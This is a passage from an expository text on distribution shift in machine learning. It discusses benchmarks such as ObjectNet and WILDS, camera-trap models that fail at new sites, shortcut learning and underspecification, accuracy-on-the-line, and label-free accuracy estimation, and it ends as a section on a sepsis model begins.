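People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. The 50,000 photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared classes, the performance of models trained on ImageNet dropped by 40–45%, even though most of the objects were centred and unobstructed.

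Recent models do much better on both tests. *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared image encoders, the part of a vision-language model that processes images. It tested them zero-shot, meaning that the model picks the class name that best fits the picture, without training on the benchmark's own examples. The last two rows of the table come from this comparison. The figures for ResNet-50 and BiT, a larger network trained on another huge image collection before ImageNet, come from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). All figures are percentages.

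| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | – | 25.9 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9 | 72.2 | – |
| BiT | 86.2 | – | 52.0 |
| PEcore G | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 |
| MoE-ViE-H | 85.1 | 80.0 | 87.0 |

BiT and PEcore G have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet but differ by 36 points on ObjectNet. The comparison may flatter the newer model, because testers can give a zero-shot model only the relevant class names to choose from. Still, a gap this large suggests that training on broader data helps with odd backgrounds and viewpoints. MoE-ViE, for example, learned from 3.5 billion pairs of images and text. (Barbu and colleagues forbade training on ObjectNet, and put a red border one pixel wide around every photograph so that developers could spot copies in their training data.)

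ObjectNet's designers created the change they wanted to study, whereas Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* from data in which the changes had already happened. It has ten tasks. In iWildCam, which has 323,847 photographs of 182 animal species, the test photographs come from different camera locations than the training photographs. Camelyon17 tests tumour detection on tissue images from new hospitals, and FMoW uses satellite images from different dates and regions. Such shifts need different remedies. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that letting a model adjust itself to unlabelled test images helped on Camelyon17, where each test set came from a different hospital, but not on FMoW. This may be because FMoW's test images mix many places and dates.

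### From 97% to 36%

A camera trap is a wildlife camera that takes a photograph when something moves in front of it. Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, collected almost three million such photographs from 18 studies in ten US states. They trained a model on a random 90% of the photographs to recognise 58 kinds of animal. It correctly classified 96.8% of the remaining photographs.

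Tabak and colleagues then tested the model on photographs from four projects that had contributed nothing to its training. Accuracy was 91.3% in Saskatchewan, Canada, but 56.2% and 50.7% on two US collections and only 36.3% on a third, from Missouri. The accuracy of a simpler model, which only separated empty photographs from those with animals, fell much less, from 97.3% to between 90.6% and 94.1% in South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. The size of the drop therefore depends on the task as well as the place. Accuracy on new collections rose as the researchers added more of the 18 studies to the training data.

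Backgrounds probably explain much of the drop. A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times, and *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) credits Beery, Van Horn and Perona with showing in 2018 that models learn to exploit this. If one camera photographs mostly deer, a model can often predict "deer" from a tree stump in the background, but that stump won't appear in images from a new camera.

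Cropping a photograph removes most of the background. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a model for 33 kinds of African animal that first finds the animal and then classifies only the area around it. On photographs from three projects absent from its training data, it named 90.1% of the animals correctly, with little difference between desert in Namibia, savanna in Kenya and woodland in Malawi. Two models trained on the same regional data, which find and name animals in a single step, scored only about 55%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of backgrounds, because the single-step models' main failing was finding no animal in about a quarter of the photographs.

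The same comparison included SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 65 million images but scored only 53.0%. It gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle family for a buffalo, in a further 31.7% of photographs. The evaluation counted these as errors because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. For rough sorting, where broader labels are good enough, SpeciesNet was right about 85% of the time.

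Sensors and their settings also affect accuracy. Many of the African model's most common mistakes, such as calling an impala a duiker (a smaller antelope), involved infrared photographs taken at night. A project in a new place may also mount its cameras at a different height or use different lighting. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark from Japanese farmland and forest, separates region, camera placement, infrared and lighting so researchers can measure the effect of each.

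### Rare animals and changing seasons

Failures on rare animals, like failures on rare diseases, barely change overall accuracy, and a test set may contain too few of these animals to measure the failure rate on them separately. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a rare animal, a test set of 10,000 photographs contains about ten. Even ten correct answers would be weak evidence that the model is reliable on rare animals, because a model that fails on 26% of such photographs still has about a 5% chance of getting ten independent ones right.

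The mix of common and rare examples in a test set can also differ from the mix in the field. In Tabak and colleagues' original 6.3 million photographs, 51% showed cattle, so they limited each species to 100,000 photographs per location. This gives rarer animals more weight in training, but it also means the 96.8% wasn't measured on the mix of photographs the cameras took.

A camera that never moves still records a changing scene, as plants grow, snow falls and animals migrate. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. They tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images of living things, and gave it a list of the species expected at each site. Its average accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

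Training a model further on a camera's past photographs can reduce its accuracy on later ones. Jeon and colleagues trained a model this way for each camera and tested it on photographs from the following period, usually about a month. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2% at 20 cameras for which they give details. Some species had barely appeared in the past photographs, and both the animals and the backgrounds had changed by the next period. A more careful training method raised the average to 82.2%. The main results give little information about the rarest animals because they leave out any species with fewer than ten photographs in a period, which the study analyses separately.

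### 10,000 photographs that count as 390

Photographs from one camera share a background, an angle and often the same animal, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. Suppose a test set has n photographs, m from each camera, and the model's errors on two photographs from the same camera have correlation ρ. The errors are unrelated if ρ is 0, and if ρ is 1 the model gets all of a camera's photographs right or all wrong.

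Write σ² for the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Adding up m results from one camera gives m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², so the variance of the sum is mσ²·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The term in square brackets is the factor by which dependence inflates the variance, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 photographs, 50 per camera and a within-camera correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 10,000 / 25.5, or about 390. For a model with 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points.

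Taking more photographs with the same 200 cameras barely increases the effective sample size, whereas doubling the number of cameras would double it. The photographs from one camera never count for more than 1/ρ independent ones, which is two in this case, so even a million photographs from these cameras would count as fewer than 400.

Evaluators can estimate the margin of error without knowing ρ. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* did this by repeatedly drawing whole cameras at random, with all their photographs, and measuring how much the accuracy varied. (One collection didn't identify its cameras, so there it drew whole sequences of photographs.) The regional model's margin was 0.7 points on 27,678 photographs, about what 7,000 independent photographs would give. SpeciesNet's margin on the same photographs was 2.7 points, equivalent to only about 1,300 independent photographs.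 The effective sample size therefore depends on how each model's errors cluster, as well as on the photographs.

### Choosing what to hold back

Dependence between photographs distorts test results more when similar photographs end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose every photograph has one near-duplicate, such as a second shot of the same deer a moment later. After a random 90/10 split like Tabak and colleagues', about 90% of test photographs have their near-duplicate in the training set. The model can score well on these by memorizing the near-duplicates.

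Splitting by site puts all of a camera's photographs in either the training set or the test set, so the score measures how well the model works on cameras that were not used in training. Splitting by date puts the later photographs in the test set, which shows the effect of seasons and migration, but the backgrounds are largely the same as in training. A reserve that will keep its cameras where they are mainly needs a split by date, while one that plans to install new cameras needs a split by site.

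Developers still publish models without either kind of test. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a model for 31 classes of image from the United Kingdom and reports results only on images from the same pool as the training data. The paper acknowledges that these results don't show whether the model will work at a new site, with a new camera or in a new season.

Splitting by site only partly solves the problem, because the sites in one collection often share equipment and working methods. The African model's classifier scored 0.991 out of 1 on animals from held-back sites in its own collection, and the model was 90.1% accurate on the three outside projects. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was a different measure and didn't require the model to find the animal. The outside test also included a search for copies of training photographs, which found 7,042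 possible matches, but closer comparison ruled them all out.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

The tree stump is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. A shortcut can improve the test score. A blurred brown shape at a camera that photographs mostly deer is probably a deer, so a model that uses the stump will get more test photographs right than one that ignores it. Training for accuracy on such data will therefore favour the shortcut.

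D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the test set but behave differently from one another on other data. If every deer in the data is clearly visible and stands beside the stump, recognising the deer and recognising the stump give the same test score. An arbitrary factor, such as the random starting weights, may then determine which of the two the model learns to recognise.

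D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices in training. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet.

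The same effect appeared in ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina and differed only in the random seed for their final stage of training. The calibration of two of these models was similar on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. Only 287 test images came from the new camera, but the variation in AUROC between models was larger than the sample size would easily explain. A successful field test of one model therefore doesn't guarantee that a retrained copy will work as well, even if the copy gets the same laboratory score.

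### What a fake-news detector learned

A popular dataset for training fake-news detectors contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Many detectors score above 98% on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits the dataset and investigates what these detectors had learned.

Verma mostly reports F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

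F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier distinguished real articles from fake ones with a perfect F1 score of 1.000 using only their subject labels, because real and fake articles never shared a label. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of real articles and almost no fake ones. After an ordinary random split, 19.4% of test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

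Removing these giveaways made little difference. Without the subject labels, a simple linear classifier scored 0.9935, and removing the duplicates and the agency's name lowered this only to 0.9814. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words, it scored 0.926. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while "video" and "Getty Images" were signs of a fake one. The classifier had learned to tell a news agency's house style from that of certain websites, and the differences in style ran through the whole text.

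Verma then trained a slightly better linear model on some subjects and tested it on others. For example, the real articles were about US politics in the training set and world news in the test set. He also split the articles by date. The table compares the results with those of a random split. The share of real articles wrongly flagged is calculated from his other figures.

| | Random split | New topics | Later dates |
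|---|---|---|---|
| Share of articles that are fake | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
| Recall | 98.8% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Real articles wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 99.3% | 70.1% | 96.7% |
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |

Average precision measures how well the model ranks fake articles above real ones, without using a threshold; a perfect ranking scores 1. On new topics, it fell by about 5 points, while F1 fell by 18. Average precision depends on how rare fakes are, although Verma treats it as unaffected. AUROC, which is unaffected by rarity, also fell, from 0.9995 to 0.9872, so the ranking had become worse, though it was still good.

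The threshold failed more badly because it stayed fixed while the scores shifted. A general rise in scores preserves the ranking but pushes more real articles over the threshold. On the new topics, the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.889, but finding that threshold requires labelled articles on those topics, which wouldn't be available for a newly installed detector.

Verma attributes most of the fall in F1 to the poorly placed threshold and the smaller share of fakes. The smaller share alone would have lowered F1 only a little, since fakes were just as rare in the date split and F1 was still 0.977. The extra false alarms would also have lowered F1 less if fakes had stayed common. When Verma resampled the new-topic articles to restore the original proportions, F1 was 0.943. Most of the fall came from the two changes together, because the model wrongly flagged a larger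 share of a much larger group of real articles.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, is more powerful than the linear model but did worse on the new topics. Its F1 was 0.9995 on held-back articles about the old topics but 0.26 on articles about the new ones, almost all of which it labelled fake. Verma repeated the training with five random seeds. Average precision was 1.0000 every time on the random split, but on the new topics it had a mean of 0.861 and a standard deviation of 0.057. The variation between seeds is a sign of underspecification. All five copies also ranked the new-topic articles less accurately than the linear model did, which suggests that they relied more on the shortcut.

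The date split barely lowered the scores because the publishers' house styles hardly changed over the period. Testing on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements, lowered them much more. AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing, and none of the three models was more accurate than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words and the original articles about 415, so some of this failure may be due to the difference in length.

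### Testing on the user's own data

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that results like Tabak and colleagues' are to be expected. A camera trap can photograph an animal at any distance and angle, against any background and alongside any other species. They say that no finite test set can cover all these combinations, so error rates in the test may differ from those in use. They conclude that most or all current measures of whether a model will transfer are severely misleading, except in tightly limited settings.

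Some models worked well in new conditions, but their original test scores didn't show where they would. Tabak and colleagues' model for finding empty photographs worked well in three countries outside North America, and the African model did well in three different habitats. However, a model that scored 96.8% on its original test went on to score 91.3% in Saskatchewan and 36.3% in Missouri.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions in which they expect a model to work. They also want papers to link to online tools where users can try the model on their own labelled images. Such a test would have exposed the problem in Missouri before anyone relied on the model there. Users would still need images from many cameras. With a within-camera correlation of 0.5, 500 photographs from five cameras count as only about ten independent ones, while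 500 from 100 cameras count as about 167.

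## Does a better test score predict better results in a new setting?

Tabak and colleagues' camera-trap model had a high test score but did badly in Missouri. Test scores could still help someone choose between models if the model that scores higher on the original data usually also does better on new data. This is true for many kinds of shift, and the relation is surprisingly regular. The relation fails on several medical datasets, and an overall average can hide the failure.

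### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data (the original accuracy) and on data from a different source (the shifted accuracy). When they plotted shifted accuracy against original accuracy, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

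The line is only straight on a stretched scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so on an ordinary scale the trend has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy into a number of standard deviations with Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a + b·Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

The table shows how well the line fits. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

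| Original data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

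On CIFAR-10, changing a network's size, training it for less time or giving it less data moved it along the same line. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in language models. A model's loss on familiar data predicted its loss on unfamiliar data, in this case computer code, better than measures of its internal geometry did.

Accuracy can fall even when the line fits well. The best model on the original ImageNet test lost more than 10 percentage points on ImageNetV2, where the line fits almost perfectly. The line is also little help in predicting how models with nearly equal scores will differ. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, so even a perfect line could not have explained their much larger differences on pixelated ones.

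### Effective robustness

A model may do well on new data simply because it is more accurate everywhere. Miller and colleagues credit Taori and colleagues (2020) with a measure that separates this from any special resistance to the shift. Effective robustness is a model's height above the line set by models trained only on the original data:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy predicted by the line

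Suppose a is −0.3 and b is 0.8. A model with 84.1% original accuracy is at 1 on the stretched scale, so the line predicts 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, or 69.1%. If the model actually scores 75% on the new data, its effective robustness is 5.9 points. A second model with 97.7% original accuracy is at 2 on the stretched scale, so the line predicts 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, or 90.3%. If it scores 90.3%, its effective robustness is zero.

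The second model is still the better one to use. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method helps with the shift itself.

### Why would the points form a line?

Miller and colleagues give a simple case in which the line follows from the mathematics. There are two equally common classes. Inputs of one class scatter around a centre μ and inputs of the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier looks at the inputs along one direction, w, which has length 1. It errs when the scatter along w is larger than the distance w·μ from the centre to the boundary, so

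Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) = w·μ / σ

Now suppose the shift multiplies the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the centres a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/γσ)·(w·Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers but scatters the points very little, because w·Δ is one coordinate of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere. Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.003 in 100,000 dimensions. With α at 0.7 and γ at 1, every linear classifier with 97.7% original accuracy has a shifted accuracy close to 91.9%.

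This argument fails if the direction of the shift is related to the classifiers. An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can align Δ with them, which makes the second term about √d times larger. Pretraining on other data can give a model information about Δ and raise it above the line. Shortcuts also break the argument, because if every classifier has learned to use a cue and the shift changes that cue, Δ is no longer random with respect to w.

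How well a test score predicts accuracy on noisy images also depends on whether the noise changes the shape of the data's spread. Real images vary far more in some directions than in others, so noise of equal size in every direction changes that shape. With such noise added to CIFAR-10 images, the R² between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same shape as the variation in the images, R² rose to 0.93, as the theory predicts.

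### Where the original score fails as a guide

Models that detected tumours in Camelyon17's tissue images with 95% accuracy on the original test scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation. One possible cause is that many images come from the same slide, which reduces the effective sample size. Miller and colleagues imitated this repetition with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images and found that it increased the variation much more in the test set than in the training set.

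In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied provenance shift, a change in how the label depends on where an example came from. One task was detecting mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two sources. They arranged the training data so that about 20% of notes from one source and 80% from the other had a positive label, then reversed the proportions in the test data. Half of all notes were positive in both sets, but a model that recognised only the source would be right about 80% of the time before the reversal and 20% after it.

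They scored models by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of source and label that a model handles worst. Across five training runs with different random seeds, this score on the original mix did not reliably predict the score after the reversal. The averages after the reversal were 83% for drug abuse, 37% for predicting patients' deaths and 51% for hate speech. The strength of the link between source and label in the test data was a much better predictor, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97. But measuring that link once a model is in use requires labels.

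Tan and colleagues compared five runs of the same training procedure, which is a narrower test than Miller and colleagues' comparison of many kinds of model. The five-run result is a reason not to use worst-group accuracy to choose between retrained copies, but it doesn't rule out that a much more accurate model would do better after the shift.

The groups on which a model does worst are also often very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used labelled validation data to choose settings, and accuracy averaged over groups was consistently higher on these data than in the final test. On one task with photographs of faces, relying on the validation accuracy led to the wrong choice of setting. If the validation data contain only two examples of a rare group, a search through many settings can easily find a model that gets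 both right by luck.

### A false line

A high R² can also come from models that have learned nothing useful. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) used census data to predict whether working adults in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year. They turned each person's row of data into a sentence, used a language model to convert the sentence into 4,096 numbers (a text embedding), and trained classifiers on the embeddings from California.

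With one training method and one language model, 125 of 203 configurations gave the same answer, "below $50,000", for everyone or almost everyone in both California and Puerto Rico. Always giving that answer is 62% accurate in California and 89% accurate in Puerto Rico, where fewer people earn $50,000 or more. The 125 models were therefore at nearly the same point on the plot, and this cluster raised R² although the remaining models did not fall along a line. Judged by accuracy, the 125 models also looked like some of the best for Puerto Rico.

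Macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, makes the failure easier to see. In Puerto Rico, a model that always predicts lower income has an F1 of 0.94 for that class and 0 for the other, which gives a macro F1 of 0.47. But Mattioli and colleagues found that the cluster created a misleading correlation in macro F1 too, so a tester also has to check how often each model gives each answer.

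The linear relationship between test scores and results in a new setting can depend on how developers represent the data. For the shift from California to Arizona, it held for neural networks trained on the original table but not for the same networks trained on text embeddings.

### When better models do worse on most of the images

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a positive correlation between original and new accuracy across a whole dataset can hide large groups of images on which the correlation is negative. They trained about 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to recognise whether an X-ray showed any medical finding, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. Across the models, accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one had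 a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search the new X-rays for a subset with the lowest possible correlation. On a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the new collection, the correlation was −0.60.

A model with higher accuracy on the original test can also have higher overall accuracy on new images, yet do worse on a group that contains most of them. Suppose model A scores 80% on the original test and model B scores 90%. On 77% of the new images, A scores 72% and B scores 70%. On the other 23%, A scores 50% and B scores 80%. Overall, B scores 72.3% on the new images and A scores 66.9%.

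An algorithm designed to find a reversal could produce one artificially. Even when model B beats model A overall, A still wins on the images that A gets right and B gets wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to select the images and another to measure the correlation. The reversal remained when the two groups had different network designs, though its strength changed. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so the algorithm was not simply picking hard images.

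The largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation (−0.3) covered about 40% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital and 25% of a set of camera-trap photographs, but only 6% of a set of sketches. The selected camera-trap photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out looked more like the training data.

The reversal also appeared in the separate test models, so it isn't peculiar to the models used to find it, but both steps used the same images. A hospital would also need to recognise such patients in advance, and the known differences are small. For example, one category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the new ones. A correlation of −0.60 also shows the direction of the trend but not its size, so the loss for the better models could be large or slight. The preprint's abstract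 described the positive correlation as "often" an artifact of averaging, while the published abstract says only that it "can be".

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can also make accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negatively correlated. To fit the wrong labels, a model has to rely on irrelevant features, which can cause errors when the data change. If training stops before the model fits the wrong labels, the usual positive correlation remains.

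It is therefore reasonable to expect a linear relationship between accuracy on the original test and accuracy in the new setting when the new data come from a similar collection process and the models differ widely in accuracy. This expectation is much less safe if the training labels are unreliable or if a cue that predicts the label may change, as when a hospital starts sending a different mix of patients. The only direct check is to label some of the new data, preferably enough to examine important groups separately.

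### Does training on web data help?

The strongest evidence that models can do better in new settings than their test scores predict came from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and 60.2% on sketches, while ResNet-101 scored 32.6% and 25.2%.

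The advantage depends on the test. Miller and colleagues found CLIP only slightly above the line on a repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the original data stayed on the usual line for that test set and for satellite images, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs. They suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles might help with wildlife but not with satellite images, which all show the ground from above.

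Web data also contain many sketches, paintings and cartoons, so sketches may not be new to CLIP. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed images from the LAION web collection that were more similar to a test image than any ImageNet training image was, then trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches to the test images could not explain most of its advantage.

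That experiment left many less similar sketches in the training data, so Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues separated LAION by style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). One training set contained only natural photographs, and another only renditions such as drawings and paintings. CLIP models trained on photographs alone did much worse on renditions than models whose training data included renditions. They concluded that examples in the test styles explain a significant part of CLIP's performance, and that web-scale training gives an illusion of generalising to new styles.

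The two results are compatible. CLIP doesn't need to train on near-copies of the test images, but it benefits greatly from training on other images in the same style. Its advantage is still real for someone whose inputs resemble common web images. There is less reason to expect the same advantage on images from a new medical scanner, which may be rare on the web.

More data of the same kind may add little robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training data. Changing an image's hue fooled the model trained on 400 million pairs 16.1% of the time. It fooled a model trained on a much larger collection from the same project 14.5% of the time, and a model trained on another company's carefully filtered data 10.8% of the time. The comparison covers only four models, and it measures attack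 success instead of how far a model's accuracy in a new setting exceeds what its test score predicts.

Vision-language models used without further training also appeared not to show the reversals that Salaudeen and colleagues found. Their correlations on the selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not count this as robustness, because the models' training data may have included the public datasets. If it didn't, both the original and the new images were unfamiliar to the models, so the comparison doesn't test the same thing as it does for models trained on the original images.

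### Estimating accuracy without labels

New data usually arrive without labels, so several methods estimate accuracy from the model's outputs. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, which works only if the model stays calibrated on the new data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects for some miscalibration. If a model is 90% accurate on labelled original data, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. If 75% of the new examples exceed that level, ATC estimates that the model is 75% accurate on the new data.

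Another method estimates accuracy on new data by comparing several models' answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies on the original and new data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models give the same answer also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Because measuring agreement doesn't require labels, a developer can find the line from agreement on the original and new data, then use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the original data.

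*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) uses the raw class scores, because converting them into probabilities discards information. It places reference points, called anchors, among the scores of labelled original examples. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that a prediction with similar scores is correct, and training adjusts the anchor's position, strength and reach. If a prediction's scores are too far from every anchor, *ALSA* uses the chance that a random guess would be correct. It then averages these chances over the new data to estimate accuracy.

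The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. ALSA has two versions, and every row uses the one that did better on the last row.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with corruptions | 9.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews, different subgroups | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
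| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.3 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Office objects from different image sources | 38.7 | 41.6 | 7.8 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three on ImageNetV2, but its estimate was off by more than 40 points on office objects. ALSA's largest error was 7.8 points, though its own developers ran these tests. Even an error of 3.2 points on ImageNetV2 is more than a quarter of the typical drop in accuracy that the estimate is meant to reveal.

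In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten earlier methods for predicting accuracy, using 29 datasets and 1,444 models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, so their results don't show how many points off an estimate would be. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its rank correlation with true accuracy was above 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions, but none was effective on iWildCam's new camera locations.

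The agreement method can fail when accuracy isn't on the line, as on Camelyon17. Its rank correlation was 0.996 on ImageNetV2 but −0.637 on Camelyon17, so someone who used it to choose a model for the new hospital would have tended to pick a worse one.

The methods were also poor at ranking models on subgroups that contradict a shortcut. In one set of face photographs, most blond people in the training data were women, and models confidently labelled blond men as not blond. Many of these methods treat high confidence as evidence of a correct answer. No method was effective on this subgroup, and two had correlations below −0.8. The test contained only 180 photographs, so the true ranking was uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such strong negative correlations.

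No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs under every kind of shift, because the inputs could look the same even if words such as "cat" and "dog" had swapped meanings. Labelling a sample from the new setting avoids this problem. With 400 independent examples, the 95% margin of error on the measured accuracy is at most about 5 percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

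## What happens to medical models after they are deployed?

Labelling new data is often slow in medicine because the label may be an event that happens days or weeks after the prediction. Doctors treat the patient in the meantime, which changes both the data the model receives and the outcome it was meant to predict. A hospital can therefore use a model for a long time without knowing how well it works.

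### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays to test pneumonia models outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. The screening was simulated, and no hospital was using the models on patients. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the US National Institutes of Health and 1.0% from a hospital network in Indiana.

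A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each training source separately, with 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The combined figure was higher because AUROC compares a random sick patient with a random healthy one, and the two often came from different hospitals. In the combined collection, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In about 73% of random pairs, the sick patient was therefore from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray higher gets all these pairs right without looking at the lungs. In another 25% of pairs both patients come from the same source, so the rule has to guess, and in the remaining 2% it is wrong:

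AUROC from the hospital alone ≈ 0.73 + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but most parts of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

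To test whether pneumonia models used this shortcut, the researchers built training sets that all had a 5% pneumonia rate overall but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a 9.9% rate and the NIH had 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.

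The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

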